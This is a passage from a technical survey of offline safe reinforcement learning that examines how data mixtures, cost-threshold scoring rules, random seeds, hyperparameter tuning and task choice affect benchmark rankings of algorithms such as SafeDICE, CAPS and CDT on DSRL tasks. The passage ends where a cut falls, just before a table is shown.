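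SafeDICE, a method from 2023, assumes that every unlabelled trajectory is either low-cost or high-cost. If α is the share of non-preferred behaviour in the unlabelled data, the distributions of state-action pairs satisfy

$$d_U=\alpha\,d_N+(1-\alpha)\,d_P\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_P=\frac{d_U-\alpha\,d_N}{1-\alpha}$$

where U stands for unlabelled, N for non-preferred and P for preferred. SafeDICE estimates the right-hand side and imitates the result. The subtraction leaves everything that does not resemble the non-preferred set, including trajectories of intermediate cost. Suppose 30% of the trajectories cost 10, 40% cost 60 and 30% cost 200. Removing the last group leaves an average cost of about 39, whereas with only the two extreme groups it would leave 10.

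Preference-based policy learning (PPL) trains a scoring function to rank every unlabelled trajectory above every non-preferred one, then uses the scores to weight behaviour cloning. It therefore treats the whole unlabelled set as safe.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, tested both methods on data that violate these assumptions. From six DSRL tasks, they took every trajectory with a reward above 50%, whatever its cost, as the unlabelled set. The non-preferred set was 50 of the high-reward trajectories from the top 30% by cost. SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most tasks, and PPL did better than both. Their method, OSIL, learns a cost function from the non-preferred set and penalizes the policy for its predicted future cost. It was the safest overall, nearly 2.8 times better than the best alternative. This ranking comes from their description of the results, which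 they plot without giving values for each method.

They suggest that SafeDICE failed because of its assumption about the mixture. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, makes that doubtful. It used the same six tasks but built the unlabelled set only from high-reward trajectories in the bottom and top quarters by cost, which is the mixture SafeDICE assumes. The table shows each method's cost minus that of a reference policy, COptiDICE trained with the true labels. The table omits a fifth method, another form of weighted cloning.

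| Task | Cloning | PPL | SafeDICE | SafeMIL | Order, lowest cost first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 | SafeMIL, SafeDICE, PPL, cloning |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 60.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 | SafeMIL, PPL, cloning, SafeDICE |
| Ant | 38.5 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 0.9 | SafeMIL, PPL, cloning, SafeDICE |
| PointCircle2 | 83.4 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 39.2 | PPL, SafeMIL, SafeDICE, cloning |
| PointGoal1 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 | SafeMIL, cloning, PPL, SafeDICE |
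| PointButton1 | −10.7 | −15.1 | −11.1 | −10.3 | PPL, SafeDICE, cloning, SafeMIL |

PPL has a lower cost than SafeDICE on five of the six tasks, though their 95% intervals are clearly separate only on Swimmer and PointCircle2. SafeDICE beats cloning on three tasks and loses to it on the other three. These results come from the mixture that should have suited SafeDICE, so it had little advantage to lose when the costs spread out. The subtraction argument may still be correct, but these two studies do not demonstrate it.

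Comparing SafeMIL with OSIL also does not isolate the effect of the data mixture. SafeMIL used 200 unlabelled trajectories per task, while OSIL used 673 on PointCircle2, and the two studies measured costs against different reference policies. SafeMIL's reference policy also had a higher cost than every method on PointButton1, so the table ranks the methods but does not show which ones stayed within a cost threshold.

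*UNIQ* (2024) includes a test on the data from the original SafeDICE work, with 300 preferred and 1,200 non-preferred trajectories in the unlabelled set and another 100 labelled as non-preferred. The UNIQ method had a lower cost than SafeDICE on both tasks. This is another comparison on a two-group mixture, and the results are again only in a plot.

In a further experiment, Burnwal and colleagues added low-reward trajectories to both sets on PointCircle2 and PointGoal1. None of the methods learned a safe policy, so ranking them on this mixture would only compare methods that failed. Low reward can result from standing still, circling or driving the wrong way, and a small non-preferred set cannot cover all of these and the dangerous behaviour too.

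*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from two labelled sources, one safe but possibly slow and the other effective but possibly unsafe. Earlier methods of this type keep the policy's distribution close to that of the safe source, so they inherit its slowness. DexDICE requires only that the policy stay among the state-action pairs in the safe data, however rare they are. In theory, changing the proportions of behaviours in the safe data should therefore affect the earlier methods but not DexDICE's constraint, as long as no behaviour disappears. With finite data, rare behaviour is harder to recognize, so the constraint would be affected too, but less. A controlled experiment could measure the difference.

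### Changing the proportions and nothing else

None of these studies reports scores for the same algorithms trained on each of several equal-sized mixtures. Size has to stay fixed because it also affects performance. When Burnwal and colleagues cut the unlabelled set on PointCircle2 from 673 trajectories to 500, 200 and 100, OSIL's performance gradually fell.

Ideally, an experimenter would mix trajectories by source policy. DSRL's files do not show which policy produced each trajectory, so the experimenter has to either record new data with labels or divide the existing trajectories into bands by total cost. Using bands takes less work, but they are only a substitute for source labels, since an unsafe policy sometimes produces a low-cost episode by chance.

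Suppose a dataset has 400 low-cost, 900 middle-cost and 700 high-cost trajectories, with average costs of 10, 60 and 110. If each mixture can take up to 60% of its trajectories from any one band, the low band limits the mixture size to 400/0.6, or 666 trajectories. The mixtures below use 600.

| Mixture | Low | Middle | High | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe | 360 | 120 | 120 | 40 |
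| Even | 200 | 200 | 200 | 60 |
| Two groups | 300 | 0 | 300 | 60 |
| Mostly unsafe | 120 | 120 | 360 | 80 |

The even and two-group mixtures have the same size and average cost but differ in whether intermediate costs occur. Comparing them would test SafeDICE's assumption directly. The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Put each band in a random order and take trajectories from the top, so that different mixtures share as many trajectories as possible.
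2. Match the rewards across bands where the data allow it. High-cost trajectories often earn more, so changing the share of unsafe data would otherwise change the average reward too.
3. Check the number of steps as well as the number of trajectories, because some episodes end early.
4. Keep the cost threshold and the reward range used for scoring the same for every mixture. Recalculating the lowest and highest reward for each sample would change the scores even if the policies behaved identically.
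5. Repeat with several random orders, and train every algorithm on the same samples.
6. Calculate Kendall's τ between samples of the same mixture, and then between samples of different mixtures.

Ranking the algorithms on two samples of the same mixture separates the effect of the proportions of safe and unsafe data from sampling variation. If the rankings from two samples of the even mixture agree no better with each other than with the ranking from the mostly safe mixture, there is no evidence that the proportions changed the ranking.

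The two-group row sets one band to zero, which removes a behaviour entirely, whereas cutting a band from 200 trajectories to 120 only makes the behaviour rarer. Mixtures that contain every band might be similar enough to share a multiverse, but a mixture that leaves one out needs its own.

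## Cost thresholds and scoring rules

DSRL uses the cost threshold κ in both training and scoring. For BC-All, which does not use κ in training, doubling the threshold halves the normalized cost. For the other methods, the policy's behaviour can change too, so the normalized cost could rise or fall. Scoring every trained policy against all the thresholds would separate κ's effect on training from its effect on scoring, without further training.

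Each published score averages 180 episodes: 20 for each of three seeds at each of three thresholds (20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two suites). Liu and colleagues average across thresholds to find algorithms that work under both strict and loose limits, and they compare this to averaging a classifier's performance over many cut-offs. However, they tuned the safety settings only at a threshold of 40.

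### How averaging can hide a violation

Suppose a policy has the same average cost C at every threshold. Its DSRL score is then

$$\frac13\left(\frac{C}{\kappa_1}+\frac{C}{\kappa_2}+\frac{C}{\kappa_3}\right)=\frac{C}{H},\qquad H=\frac{3}{1/\kappa_1+1/\kappa_2+1/\kappa_3}$$

For a policy whose cost does not depend on the threshold, averaging over the three thresholds is the same as applying a single limit equal to their harmonic mean, which is 34.3 for Safety-Gymnasium and 17.1 for the other suites.

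Under cost limits of 20, 40 and 80, a Safety-Gymnasium policy with a cost of 30 has normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. These average 0.875, so the policy counts as safe even though its cost is 50% above the strictest limit. A policy with a cost of 36 averages 1.05 and counts as unsafe, although it also exceeds only the strictest limit. A policy with a fixed cost meets all three limits only if its average is at most 20/34.3, or 0.58.

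BC-All is a policy of this kind, so multiplying its published scores by H gives its approximate cost. It counts as safe on seven tasks. On four of them its cost exceeds the strictest limit, 20: about 33 on PointGoal1, 31 on PointPush2 and CarPush2, and 21 on PointPush1. On CarGoal2 and PointButton1 it counts as unsafe, although its cost of about 36 is below two of the three limits.

When an algorithm does respond to κ, the average gives most weight to the strictest threshold. One extra unit of cost raises the average by 1/60 at a threshold of 20 but only 1/240 at a threshold of 80. Low costs at the looser thresholds can still offset a violation at the strictest one.

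### Alternative scoring rules

The table compares three invented policies under different rules.

| Policy | Cost at κ = 20 | Cost at κ = 40 | Cost at κ = 80 | Average normalized cost | Worst normalized cost | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 2 |
| B | 19 | 38 | 76 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 |
| C | 18 | 36 | 100 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 2 |

Policies A and B both count as safe under DSRL's average, but only B does under a rule based on the worst threshold, because only B stays within every limit. The worst-threshold rule matches the most natural meaning of "safe", but it is strict for policies near the limit, because the largest of three noisy estimates tends to be too high.

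Reporting each threshold separately keeps the most information. A reader who can tolerate a cost of 80 learns that A and B are acceptable, and one who needs a cost of at most 20 learns that B and C are. But this produces three rankings instead of one, each based on 60 episodes instead of 180.

All these rules use the average cost over episodes. A benchmark can instead score the share of episodes with costs within the threshold. Suppose one policy has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 300 in the tenth, while another always has a cost of 22. At a threshold of 20, both are unsafe on average, and the second ranks higher because its average is 22 and the first's is 30. By share of episodes, the first ranks higher, with 90% against 0%. The share doesn't reflect how far an episode exceeds the threshold, so a cost of 21 counts the same as a cost of 300.

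In *Certified Safety Curation*, cloning on the selected trajectories and BC-Safe were each safe on 12 of 15 tasks by average cost. Yet Haroon and Fleming report a 22% probability that an episode exceeds its limit with their method, 24% with BC-Safe and 63% with BC-All. In a stricter test of the average, which requires a statistical upper bound on expected cost to be within the limit, their method passed with every training seed on 10 tasks.

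Finally, a benchmark can score a policy by the share of tasks on which it is safe. A very high cost on one task then can't dominate the result, the way BCQ-Lag's cost on HalfCheetahVelocity dominates its suite average. But this score ignores reward. In DSRL's results, CPQ is safe on 20 of the 38 tasks, only one fewer than CDT, but nine of those 20 are driving tasks on which CPQ's reward is negative.

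### CAPS and results at separate thresholds

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method, CAPS, at several separate thresholds. They designed it for limits that change after training. One of their examples is a crop-spraying drone that has to cover as much of a field as its battery allows. CAPS works as follows:

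1. Train one policy to maximize reward and another to minimize cost, using a shared neural network. Keep the estimates of future reward and future cost that this training produces.
2. At each step of an episode, compute the action each policy would take.
3. Discard an action if its estimated future cost, plus the cost so far, exceeds κ.
4. Of the actions that remain, take the one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, take the one with the lowest estimated cost.

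Only the third step uses the threshold, so one trained system can serve any limit. That step needs accurate cost estimates. When Chemingui and colleagues replaced both the reward and cost estimates with ones from a standard evaluation method, CAPS became overly cautious and earned much less reward. Replacing only the reward estimates made little difference, which fits Lee and colleagues' argument that cost estimates need more accuracy than reward estimates.

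CAPS has two versions, one built on the offline algorithm IQL and the other on SAC+BC. The table compares both with CDT, which can also change its limit without retraining, and shows how many of the 38 DSRL tasks each method completed safely. The last row uses DSRL's average over three thresholds.

| Limit in Safety-Gymnasium | Limit in other suites | CAPS (IQL) | CAPS (SAC+BC) | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
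| 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 30 | 15 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 40 | 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 80 | 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |
| 20, 40 and 80 | 10, 20 and 40 | 34 | 30 | 19 |

CAPS (IQL) leads at the four strictest settings, CAPS (SAC+BC) leads at the two loosest, and CDT is third at every setting. CAPS (SAC+BC) leads by only one task at one of the loosest settings and two at the other, so the change of order is weak evidence about which version is better.

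The paper's main result is that CAPS (IQL) is safe on 34 of 38 tasks when results are averaged across cost limits, but it is safe on fewer at each separate limit. At the strictest of DSRL's three limits, it is safe on only 28. At least six of the 34 tasks therefore count as safe only because of the averaging, unless differences between test runs explain some of them. CAPS (IQL) is also safe on four more tasks than CAPS (SAC+BC) on average, but on two fewer at the loosest limit.

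Task counts can hide changes on individual tasks. Chemingui and colleagues also list the scores of CAPS (IQL) and CDT at each of three cost limits. The ranks below follow the rule that puts safe agents first.

| Task | Limit | CAPS (IQL) reward, normalized cost | CDT reward, normalized cost | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 0.32, 1.54 | 0.69, 3.17 | CAPS |
| PointGoal1 | 30 | 0.46, 0.75 | 0.69, 1.30 | CAPS |
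| PointGoal1 | 60 | 0.57, 0.50 | 0.73, 0.62 | CDT |
| CarPush1 | 10 | 0.17, 0.48 | 0.28, 2.23 | CAPS |
| CarPush1 | 30 | 0.19, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.78 | CDT |
| CarPush1 | 60 | 0.19, 0.13 | 0.33, 0.54 | CDT |

As the limit loosens, CDT overtakes CAPS on four of the 16 Goal, Button, Push and Circle tasks: the two above, plus CarGoal1 and PointPush1. On PointPush1, CDT leads by only 0.01 in reward at the loosest limit. CAPS ranks higher at all three limits on 11 tasks, and CDT does on one. Neither method was retrained between limits, so these reversals come from the change in limit, not from new training data or a new training run.

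The reversals happen because CDT's cost barely changes with its target cost on some tasks. Converted back to raw units, its cost on PointGoal1 is 32, 39 and 37 at limits of 10, 30 and 60, so it counts as safe only at the limit of 60, and only because the limit rose. On SwimmerVelocity its cost is 10, 29 and 57, just within each limit. CDT also needs a target reward, and Chemingui and colleagues had to estimate suitable ones for these limits from those its developers supplied. Better reward targets might have given different costs.

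### Average cost and worst-case safety

An algorithm that performs best under a limit on expected cost may perform poorly under a ban on any unsafe event, and vice versa.

Expected cost suits harms that add up and can balance out. A farm with a limit on its average fertilizer use over many seasons can exceed that average in one season and use less in the next. In a highly random environment, an agent may be unable to satisfy a ban, or may satisfy it only by doing nothing, while a limit on the average still allows useful work.

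The case for worst-case safety is that some harms cannot be averaged away. A robot that breaks in one episode gains nothing from ten careful ones. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, therefore require the total cost to stay at zero. Their definition of a safe state looks ahead:

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t)$$

Here h is positive in an unsafe state and zero or negative otherwise, and the maximum covers every later step of an episode that starts in s. If $V_h^*(s)$ is positive, even the best policy will eventually reach an unsafe state. For example, the value is positive for a robot moving too fast to stop before a wall, even before it hits anything. An expected-cost constraint adds up the costs, so a policy can satisfy it despite a few unsafe steps, but a single unsafe step is enough to make the maximum positive.

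Xue and colleagues point out that people who collect data in dangerous settings stop the robot before it crashes. The dataset then has few or no unsafe examples, and an algorithm may treat the moment before a crash as safe. Their method uses a language model to turn a written safety rule into a cost function, then simulates what would have happened next. A benchmark with this kind of data poses a different problem from DSRL, whose datasets contain many violations.

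The two questions have the same answer when the threshold is zero, because costs are never negative and an average of zero means that practically every episode has a cost of zero. They are still close at low thresholds because, by Markov's inequality, the share of episodes with a cost of at least a cannot exceed the average cost divided by a. For example, up to one episode in eight could have a cost of 200 or more if the average is 25, but at most one in 100 could if the average is 2.

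Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, used a cost threshold of 2 rather than the 25 they describe as conventional. Their method learns online, by acting in the simulator, and predicts the results of its actions with a learned model of the environment. They argue that a cost near zero is a reasonable target in Safety-Gymnasium because the robot starts in a safe place and could stay there. On five tasks with camera images, one version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, with 94% less cost.

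SafeDreamer does not set the cost limit to zero on these tasks because its learned model predicts a tiny cost even in safe states. With a zero limit, no plan would have qualified, and the robot would have become too cautious to learn. On two tasks with simpler sensor data, the paper sets SafeDreamer's limit to zero but the other methods' limit to 2, so the other methods were not optimized for the same level of safety.

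How much reward an algorithm loses under a strict cost limit depends on the task. Compared with a similar algorithm that ignores cost, SafeDreamer cut the cost from 580 to 0.04 on a car-racing task where skidding incurs a cost, and lost less than 2% of the reward. On a Formula One track with barriers, it cut the cost from 56 to 0.4 and lost 21% of the reward. A loose limit is hard to defend on the first task, since an algorithm can reach near-zero cost there with little loss of reward.

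Even an expected-cost limit is difficult to enforce step by step when outcomes are random. Suppose the limit is 20 and an action leads, with equal probability, to a lucky state where the agent can avoid further cost or an unlucky one where the lowest possible cost is 40. The expected cost can be kept to 20, so the action is allowed. An agent that only subtracts past costs from the limit still has 20 left in either state. In the lucky state it may incur all 20 to earn more reward, and in the unlucky one it cannot avoid 40, so the average rises to 30.

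*Beyond Hard Constraints* proposes a different update for the allowance δ after each step:

$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

$Q_C^*(s,a)$ is the lowest expected cost after taking action a in state s, $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the next state, and γ is the discount factor. Ignoring discounting, the example gives an allowance of 0 in the lucky state and 40 in the unlucky one, so the average stays at 20. This is correct for an expected-cost limit, but half the episodes have twice the permitted cost. A limit of 20 on every episode would rule out the action.

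CAPS subtracts past costs directly, and its safety guarantee is weaker when outcomes depend on chance. Chemingui and colleagues prove that, with perfect cost estimates, its expected cost is at most κ + Tε whenever some policy can meet the cost limit κ. T is the number of steps, and ε is the most that chance can change the lowest achievable future cost in one step. In a deterministic environment, ε is zero, so expected cost stays within κ. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.1 adds 100 to the bound, more than any of DSRL's thresholds.

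### Thresholds and rules in published work

The table lists the limits and definitions of safety in the studies above.

| Work | Cost threshold | Tasks | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (DSRL) | 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium; 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere | 38 | Normalized cost, averaged over the thresholds, within 1 |
| Chemingui and colleagues (CAPS) | As in DSRL, plus separate limits from 5 to 80 | 38 | As in DSRL, plus a count at each limit |
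| *Certified Safety Curation* | 20 for velocity tasks, 25 for navigation | 15 in Safety-Gymnasium | Average cost within the limit |
| Huang and colleagues (SafeDreamer) | 2, or 0 for SafeDreamer with simple sensor data | 5 with camera images, 2 with simple sensor data | Average cost close to zero |
| *Beyond Hard Constraints* | Adjustable after training | DSRL tasks, grid worlds and ship navigation | Expected discounted cost within the limit |
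| Xue and colleagues | 0 | Safety-Gymnasium tasks with few or no unsafe examples | No unsafe step |

The 2026 paper on latent feasibility guidance uses the same cost limits as the strictest setting in the CAPS comparison. CAPS (IQL) was safe on only 18 of 38 tasks in that setting, compared with 34 under DSRL's rule, so the DSRL result doesn't indicate how it would perform under the 2026 paper's limits.

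Three of these studies trained some of the same algorithms, so their rankings of those algorithms can be compared. The table shows the number of safe results on the 15 tasks in *Certified Safety Curation*. The first two result columns use DSRL's average over three thresholds, and the last uses a single threshold of 20 or 25.

| Algorithm | DSRL | CAPS paper | *Certified Safety Curation* |
|---|---|---|---|
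| BC-Safe | 13 | Not tested | 12 |
| CDT | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| CPQ | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| COptiDICE | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| BC-All | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The order of the algorithms hardly changes between DSRL and *Certified Safety Curation*, with a Kendall's τ-b of 0.95 and a tie for last place as the only difference. Across all 38 tasks, however, CDT and CPQ change places between two papers that use the same rule and thresholds. In DSRL, CDT is safe on 21 tasks and CPQ on 20, while the scores in the CAPS paper give 18 and 20. (The text of the CAPS paper gives 19 for CDT and calls it the second-best method.) Retraining the algorithms was enough to reverse this pair, so a similar reversal between papers with different rules would not show that the rules caused it.

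Studies can also find similar numbers of safe tasks but disagree about which tasks are safe. DSRL and *Certified Safety Curation* each find BC-All safe on two tasks. Both include CarGoal1, but the second task is PointGoal1 in DSRL and Walker2d in *Certified Safety Curation*. The PointGoal1 verdicts differ because of the scoring rule. BC-All's cost there was about 33 in one study and 37 in the other, and a limit of 25 would reject both. The Walker2d verdicts differ because the policies performed differently. BC-All's cost was about 133 in DSRL and 10 in Haroon and Fleming's run, so any single limit between those values would give opposite verdicts.

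## Separating dataset effects from seeds, tuning and task selection

Two teams trained the same simple algorithm, BC-All, on the same Walker2d recordings and reported very different costs. If one team had also changed the dataset, a reader might well have attributed the difference to the data. Ranks can also change because one algorithm had a lucky training run, was tuned more carefully, or happened to suit the chosen tasks. Researchers who vary the dataset in a multiverse analysis have to rule out these explanations before they can attribute a change in ranking to the data.

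### Random seeds

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as a network's initial weights and the order of the training data. Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on a running task, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two averages looked like the results of different algorithms.

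*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) criticized reporting a mean or median from a handful of runs without its uncertainty. It recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, with a bootstrap interval. To calculate the interval, an analyst randomly draws the same number of runs from each task, with replacement, and recalculates the interquartile mean. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these means form the interval. Three runs allow only ten different resamples of a task, so the interval is not very informative for a single task and is more useful for a whole suite.

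In safe learning, the interquartile mean suits reward better than cost because it can discard extreme costs, which a safety benchmark should keep. It lowers BCQ-Lag's average cost in Safety-Gymnasium from 3.29 to 2.21, partly by discarding the extreme result on HalfCheetahVelocity.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) measured how many seeds safe-learning algorithms need. CRAX is a fast simulator whose tasks are partly based on Safety-Gymnasium, and its algorithms learn by trial and error, not from recorded data. The team trained eight algorithms on eight tasks, with 20 seeds each. On average, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With three seeds, the intervals of different algorithms overlapped for most of training, so their ranking was unclear. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20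 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

The same paper in effect contains a small replication. It reports results on Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards, from ten seeds in one table and three in another, with the same settings and training length. The cost limit is 25. PPOLag and PPOPID both add a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, and PPOPID adjusts the multiplier more responsively. P3O uses a penalty that grows while the agent exceeds the cost limit, and FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy.

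| Algorithm | Ten seeds: reward, cost | Three seeds: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 64.3, 24.4 | 52.8, 25.4 |
| PPOLag | 26.6, 17.6 | 32.1, 25.2 |
| PPOPID | 17.2, 19.9 | 20.8, 25.2 |
| P3O | 47.7, 26.7 | 47.9, 25.3 |

Under the rule that ranks safe agents above unsafe ones, FOCOPS ranks first with ten seeds and last with three, where all four algorithms narrowly exceed the cost limit. Some of the difference may come from measurement, because the paper describes scoring final policies in one place and training episodes in another. But costs close to the limit are expected, because these algorithms push cost up to the limit, which usually earns more reward. Whether an algorithm is classed as safe then depends on tenths of a unit of cost.

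### Unequal tuning

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and their scores under different settings follow the same bell curve with standard deviation σ. The developers of one try 50 settings for their own algorithm and five for its rival, then report the best score of each. On average, the best of 50 is 2.25σ above the mean and the best of five is 1.16σ above, so their algorithm appears better by more than a standard deviation. Some of this advantage comes from better settings and some from lucky seeds, and retraining each algorithm with its chosen settings and new seeds removes only the part due to luck.

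In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten offline algorithms on 114 datasets, usually trying 200 settings for each pairing of algorithm and dataset. The datasets come from Minari, the maintained successor to D4RL, or from its data-generation code. The study ranks algorithms by reward alone, so it bears on offline rankings in general and only indirectly on safety.

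On 49 of the datasets, Omi and colleagues also ran the original implementations with their published or closest available settings. BCQ beat IQL in those runs, but tuning reversed their order on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from the policy that produced the data. Behaviour cloning, which is often near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, moved to around the middle on robot and navigation tasks. A cloning method that filters the data by reward ranked first on Atari games.

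Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations, or 83% when outlying settings were excluded. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much between seeds as between settings. Extra seeds therefore cannot make up for a poor search over settings, but they matter a good deal once the search is adequate.

On robot and navigation tasks, most of the improvement in score came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, but the ranking of algorithms was still moving towards the full search's order. A developer who stops tuning when scores level off may therefore have a good policy for every algorithm but rank the algorithms incorrectly. On Atari, the ranking settled sooner, mostly within 10 to 25 settings.

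Some algorithms perform poorly even with better tuning. CQL, which deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions, came last on the robot and navigation tasks but third on Atari. Omi and colleagues suspected their own code, so they also ran the original implementation. It performed about as well as their tuned version, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the poor results.

### Counting the episodes that tuning uses

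To find out which settings work best, a developer normally runs the candidate policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, argue that many papers do this extensively without reporting how many episodes they used, so their scores partly reflect different tuning budgets. Their protocol makes the budget explicit:

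1. Define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each hyperparameter, the same for every dataset.
2. Draw settings at random from those ranges, train 20 policies, and record the rewards from many episodes of each.
3. Pick eight of the policies at random and simulate a developer who can run only one episode at a time. A bandit algorithm chooses which policy to try next, favouring those with a high average so far or few trials.
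4. After each episode, find the policy that looks best at that point and note its true average reward.
5. Repeat the simulation 500 times and plot the average result against the number of episodes.

Jackson and colleagues applied the protocol to ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets. The published advantages of ReBRAC and IQL partly held. ReBRAC, which penalizes departures from the recorded actions, was best at some budget on five datasets and IQL on four, but each lost to other methods on other datasets.

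MOPO, MOReL and COMBO learn a model of the environment from the data and train partly on its predictions. Their advantages were limited to locomotion, the only kind of task tested in the papers that introduced them. On the other datasets, none of the three ranked above sixth or beat behaviour cloning at any budget. Even on locomotion, some comparisons are very noisy. On one dataset for the one-legged hopper, MOPO averaged 47 over five seeds with a standard deviation of 51, while cloning averaged 56 with a standard deviation of 5.

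More testing sometimes made the simulated developer's choice worse for a while. On the same hopper dataset, ReBRAC produced a group of policies with lower average rewards than the best ones but higher maximum rewards. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies, because one lucky episode can make one look best.

The same problem exists for cost, where it is more dangerous. The policy in the earlier example has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 300 in the tenth, so its true average is 30. A test of 20 episodes has a 39% chance of including at most one bad episode, which gives an average of 15 or less and makes the policy look safe at a threshold of 20. DSRL also uses 20 episodes to evaluate each seed at each threshold.

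### Tuning safe algorithms under one cost limit

Tomilin and colleagues tested how sensitive four safe algorithms are to their settings, changing one setting at a time and using three seeds for each value. They kept the cost limit at 25, so it cannot explain differences in the results. The table shows the effect of PPO's clip parameter on Point Push. A smaller value removes the incentive for large changes to the policy in one update. FOCOPS has no such parameter, so its result is the same in every row.

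| Clip parameter | FOCOPS reward, cost | PPOLag reward, cost | PPOPID reward, cost | P3O reward, cost | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (default) | 50.3, 24.2 | 25.3, 24.6 | 31.4, 25.2 | 34.0, 25.3 | FOCOPS, PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O |
| 0.2 | 50.3, 24.2 | 74.7, 25.1 | 75.3, 24.9 | 66.7, 25.4 | PPOPID, FOCOPS, PPOLag, P3O |
| 0.1 | 50.3, 24.2 | 81.2, 24.9 | 81.4, 25.1 | 82.1, 25.9 | PPOLag, FOCOPS, PPOPID, P3O |

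The ranking again puts safe agents first. Each of the three clip values produces a different winner. PPOLag and PPOPID swap places because their costs move by 0.2 around the limit, which is probably noise, but the change relative to FOCOPS is much larger. Ranked by reward alone, FOCOPS falls from first to last because the other three algorithms earn at least twice as much with the smallest clip value as with the default.

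Changing only the clip parameter tunes the algorithms unequally, because it cannot help FOCOPS. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the FOCOPS setting that controls how strongly it resists changes to the policy, its reward rose from 53 to 71 with cost at a safe level. Those runs were longer than the ones in the table, so the figures are not fully comparable, but they suggest that tuning both algorithms would remove most of PPOLag's 31-point lead at the smallest clip value.

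On Point Push and an easier navigation task, the costs of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one configuration. Reward depended strongly on ordinary settings, such as the clip parameter and the bonus for varied actions, and much less on the safety settings. A developer who tunes only the safety settings may therefore miss the ones that determine the ranking.

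### How DSRL tuned its baselines

Liu and colleagues tuned DSRL's algorithms in three steps. First, they started from the Tianshou library's default settings, removed the cost limit, and adjusted common settings such as the learning rate until the agent could complete the task, which took only a few trials for most of the underlying algorithms. Second, they set the cost threshold to 40 and searched a grid of safety settings, such as the strength of the penalty on cost. Third, they searched settings specific to one algorithm, such as the number of attention heads in CDT.

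The paper does not report the grid sizes or the number of trials for each algorithm, so readers cannot check whether the tuning was equal. The choice of 40 as the threshold may also matter, since it is the middle threshold in Safety-Gymnasium but the loosest in the other two suites, where DSRL also scores algorithms at 10 and 20. A penalty strength that works at 40 may be too weak at 10. BC-All and BC-Safe have no penalty to set, so they avoid this problem.

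The team judged candidate settings by running policies in the simulator. They explain that they wanted to test the algorithms' maximum capabilities, and that tuning without a simulator is still an open problem. This is a reasonable defence when comparing algorithms, provided that each received a similar amount of tuning. But the published scores may be too optimistic for someone who has recorded data and no simulator. In safe learning, trying out candidate policies can also cause the harm that the offline setting is meant to prevent.

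DSRL trains each algorithm with only three seeds, and the standard deviations in its results table do not reliably show how much those seeds differ. They are supposed to cover variation across the three cost thresholds too. If a policy's cost is the same at all three thresholds, its normalized costs are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, which alone gives a standard deviation of 53% of the mean. COptiDICE's cost on CarCircle2 is 7.99 ± 4.23, or 53%, so the thresholds can account for practically all of it. BC-All ignores the threshold, so its standard deviation should also be at least 53% of its mean, but the table gives 6.44 ± 0.19, or 3%. The two standard deviations seem to measure different things, so they cannot be used to compare how noisy the algorithms are. Separate scores for each seed would show this.

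Weak implementations can spread from one paper to the next. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is a safe algorithm that tries to keep expected cost within the limit at every update. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues note that Safety Gym's version of CPO failed in that benchmark's own tests, and that many papers that adopted such code reported suboptimal results. According to the *FSRL* README, CPO can be safe on most tasks with suitable hyperparameters and the package's own code. Neither passage gives figures, both promote the team's own software, and the journal version omits the preprint's remark. If the remark is right, however, several papers that found CPO unsafe would amount to a single finding about one implementation.

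### The choice of tasks

Omi and colleagues measured how often a smaller benchmark would produce a different winner. They drew 2,000 random subsets of the 57 robot and navigation datasets at each of several sizes. The table shows how often an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of their measures.

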